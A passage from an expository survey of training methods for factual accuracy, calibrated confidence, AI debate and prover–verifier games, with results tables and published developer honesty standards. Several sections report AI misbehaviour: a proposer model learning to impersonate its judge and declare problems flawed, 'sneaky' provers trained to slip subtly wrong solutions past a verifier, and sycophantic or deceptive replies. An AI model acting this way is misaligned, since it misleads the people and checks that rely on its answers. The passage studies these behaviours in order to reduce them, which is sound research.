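Training for helpfulness alone added more false claims than true ones, while training for factuality alone improved helpfulness much less. The full method used factuality pairs only for instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. It also started from a model fine-tuned partly on its own factual answers. The resulting model was as helpful as one given ordinary preference training and made fewer errors. It still made slightly more false claims per biography than it had before preference training, but they were a smaller share of all its claims.

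Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers because of a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B. The model's biographies were 55% accurate when it wrote them with the help of a search system and 39% accurate when it did not. Training the model to prefer the search-based texts over its own reduced its accuracy without search to 23.5%, apparently because it learned to state details that only a search could supply. Training it instead on its own texts, ranked by accuracy, raised its accuracy from 39% to 41.6%.

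*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this lesson by basing the reward on facts that the starting model already expresses and the researchers have verified, which avoids web searches during training. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead uses true-or-false labels to correct existing preference pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one.

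### Accurate answers that people still want to read

A model can score well on factual accuracy by making one safe claim, or by reciting true facts that nobody asked for. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early model that was asked who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, they tested a reward with three parts:

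reward = correct claims / (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + correct claims) + μ × quality

Quality is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and quality. An automatic checker extracted the claims from each answer and compared them with web search results. The table shows averages over six sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the original model.

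| What the reward counted | Accuracy | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% (reference) |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for accuracy and quality improved every measure in the table and cut unsupported claims per answer from 22.1 to 10.8, so there was no trade-off compared with the original model. But among the newly trained models, accuracy and appeal still conflicted, as the one with the highest accuracy, 74.5%, gave the least popular answers.

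The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimisation on fixed pairs reached almost the same accuracy (67.8%), but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues used no human readers or fact-checkers, so their findings that accuracy rose and appeal did not fall both depend on automatic judges.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested a more specific measure of usefulness in *From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026). For each question, language models wrote a checklist of the points a good answer should cover. The researchers then trained Qwen3 4B with rewards for factual support, checklist coverage, or a mixture of both plus a small term for overall relevance.

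| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |
| Mixture | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |

Training for support alone taught the model to say less, even in stories, which offered little to fact-check. The mixture beat the original model on every measure. With an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, it again improved support, coverage and creative writing, but claims per answer fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8. The mixture lost much of the gain in support that came from training for support alone, partly because the scoring fails an answer for a single unsupported sentence. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 12 claims passes 54%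 of the time and one with 25 passes 28%.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Training that rewards only correct answers encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and its confidence in it, q, between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses this formula, in which c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

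reward = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted part is the Brier score, long used to grade weather and other forecasts. It makes a confident error cost more than a hesitant one:

- Wrong answer with 90% confidence: 0 − 0.9² = −0.81
- Wrong answer with 40% confidence: 0 − 0.4² = −0.16

Understating confidence in a right answer also lowers the reward, which is 0.99 at 90% confidence but only 0.64 at 40%. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

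Some ways of scoring confidence lack this second property. The logarithmic score, for example, punishes confident errors without limit. If the formula used it, a model that gave its best answer a 30% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of about −0.31. It could get 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The reward would therefore favour the false answer, even though the stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

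Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with an ordinary reward for correctness. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with the ordinary reward. On six unrelated sets of questions, RLCR was slightly more accurate (56.2% against 53.9%), and the gap was 21 points instead of 46. A gap of 21 points is still too large for a user to rely on the model's stated confidence on a new subject.

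Training with the ordinary reward also worsened calibration on those other subjects. RLCR therefore removed most of the conflict between accuracy and calibration in this experiment. The researchers did not measure whether readers liked the answers, and raters in earlier preference data gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty.

Later papers describe limits of this approach. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that a right answer with 0% confidence gets the same reward as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Its alternative gives every right answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that training provides feedback only on the confidence levels the model tries, so a model that always states 95% gets no feedback on what reward 40% would have received.

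Accuracy and calibration can also conflict. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared reward formulas on a scale from those that lead to overconfidence to those that lead to underconfidence. Moving towards underconfidence left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, while calibration improved at first and then levelled off or, on some measures, got worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tries to avoid the conflict by using separate training signals for the answer and the stated confidence. The confidence target combines whether the answer was right with how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right.

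### Debate

The factuality and calibration rewards mostly depend on a reference text or an answer key. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. The method is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and three rounds of argument. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

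| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

The researchers made debaters and advisers more persuasive mainly with best-of-N sampling, choosing the argument that another model predicted the judge would find most convincing. This selection used no information about which answer was right. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

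An opponent makes it harder to persuade someone of a false claim. In the battery example, no one contradicts the chatbot when it claims 90% capacity. If a rival can show the customer the line of the data sheet that lists 70%, the customer is much more likely to catch the error. Better debaters on both sides find more of the evidence in the story, which contains more evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one.

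Quotations mattered for the same reason. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Without quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate when it saw arguments without quotations and more accurate when it saw quotations without arguments. The prose therefore helped the wrong side, so the benefit came from contested evidence rather than eloquence.

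Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. When judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

Jones and colleagues studied persuasion by a single model. In one of their experiments, they found that arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones. They suggest that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. In Khan's debates, the advantage grew as models became more persuasive, but those models faced an opponent and had their quotations checked.

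### Later debate experiments

In 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, short written debates did not help people who were under time pressure. Later results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19, many with strong views on the subject. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while language models that imitated judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

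*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Chance could explain Claude Sonnet 4's fall (p = 0.068).

The quality of the critic may explain some failures. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate gave better training labels than a judge's own assessment only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A weaker critic's objections carry too little information about which answer is true.

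Debaters may also hold false beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. This helps the judge when the belief is correct, but if both debaters share a misconception, it gives an advantage to the side defending it. The experiment used subjective questions, so it could not measure how often judges chose the correct answer.

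Khan's team selected persuasive arguments but did not train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained one model, Alice, to propose solutions and another, Bob, to criticise them before an AI judge. When Alice trained without Bob, it learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge, adopt an authoritative tone and declare problems flawed. With Bob included, accuracy on new problems took longer to reach its peak but stayed there as training continued. This is good evidence that an opponent can prevent a model from exploiting its judge, at least for problems whose answers researchers can check.

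### Prover–verifier games

Training a model only to give correct answers can make those answers harder to check, and therefore less useful. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to get the right final answer to primary-school mathematics problems, with no reward for clarity. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved the same problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution were slower and less accurate on those from later in training.

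To keep the solutions readable, the researchers used a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role earns a reward for being correct and convincing the verifier, and the sneaky role for being wrong and convincing it.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the next round begins.

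After several rounds, people were as good at checking the helpful solutions as the ones the model wrote before this training, and the model was substantially more accurate than before. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at about 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner's team calls this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

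The game also produces a model that is good at deception. The errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler and people became worse at spotting them, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding provers only for convincing the verifier. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, these provers could still convince it with mostly wrong answers until the fourth round. In the full game, rewarding persuasion favored accurate answers because the reward also used an answer key.

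Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by training one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the same final answer. The translator gets no positive reward for making a wrong answer convincing. The combined system scored 56.9% on new problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the original game.

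This seems to remove a trade-off, but Kim and Lee measured only half of it. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They also suggest that their version of the original game may have done badly partly because the model could not reason before writing its proof. A translated solution can show that the answer is right, but it does not make the model more honest about its own reasoning, because it does not record how the solver found the answer.

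### Where the truth comes from

The methods differ in what they need to know during training, which limits where a developer can use them.

| Method | Source of truth in training | Effect on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality reward plus quality or coverage | Web search, supplied texts or general knowledge, checked by a model | Better than the original model on both sides; the highest accuracy still costs appeal |
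| Factuality from the model's own confidence | None outside the model | Fewer errors, but sometimes fewer correct claims too |
| Calibration reward | Answer key | Much better calibration with little change in accuracy; some stricter formulas lower accuracy |
| Debate | Evidence the judge can verify, plus a capable critic | More persuasive debaters can make judges more accurate |
| Original prover–verifier game | Answer key | Easier to check but less accurate than training for correctness alone |
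| Separate solver and translator | Answer key | No loss of accuracy; ease of checking untested with people |

A factuality reward that checks claims against Wikipedia trains the model to repeat Wikipedia's errors, and a calibration reward based on a wrong answer key trains it to be confident in wrong answers. A reward based on the model's own confidence can be used on any subject, but it cannot correct the model's existing errors. Debate needs no answer key, but its best results came from questions whose answers were in a text that a program could search for quotations, and many political and personal questions have no such text.

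These experiments also tested accuracy more than honesty, so their success does not show that a model will stay honest when a company tells it to sell something. None of them rewarded a model for being both persuasive and truthful.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish the standards they train their models to follow. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell its models not to flatter users or mislead them, whether by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids even white lies, and also forbids creating a false impression through true statements or selective emphasis. Chatbot C, which mentioned the battery's second year but not its tenth, would fall short of both standards.

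The constitution allows Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It does not count a persuasive essay the user asked for as a lie, because nobody takes the essay for Claude's own view. The Model Spec permits political persuasion aimed at a general audience but not persuasion tailored to a particular person or group. In the largest persuasion trial, tailoring had little effect, but asking for facts and evidence made the most persuasive models less accurate. Only the rules on honesty cover that loss of accuracy, since the rule against tailoring would not prevent it.

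Published measurements of whether training meets these standards are limited. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward. In its own tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. It also reported that deceptive replies in conversations representative of ordinary use fell from 4.8% with its earlier model o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5's reasoning version. The new models differed from the old ones in many other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reward.

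Such training can also make a model less appealing to users, as with GPT-5. Many users found it colder than GPT-4o and asked for the older model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company then made GPT-5 warmer and said that sycophancy did not rise in its internal tests.
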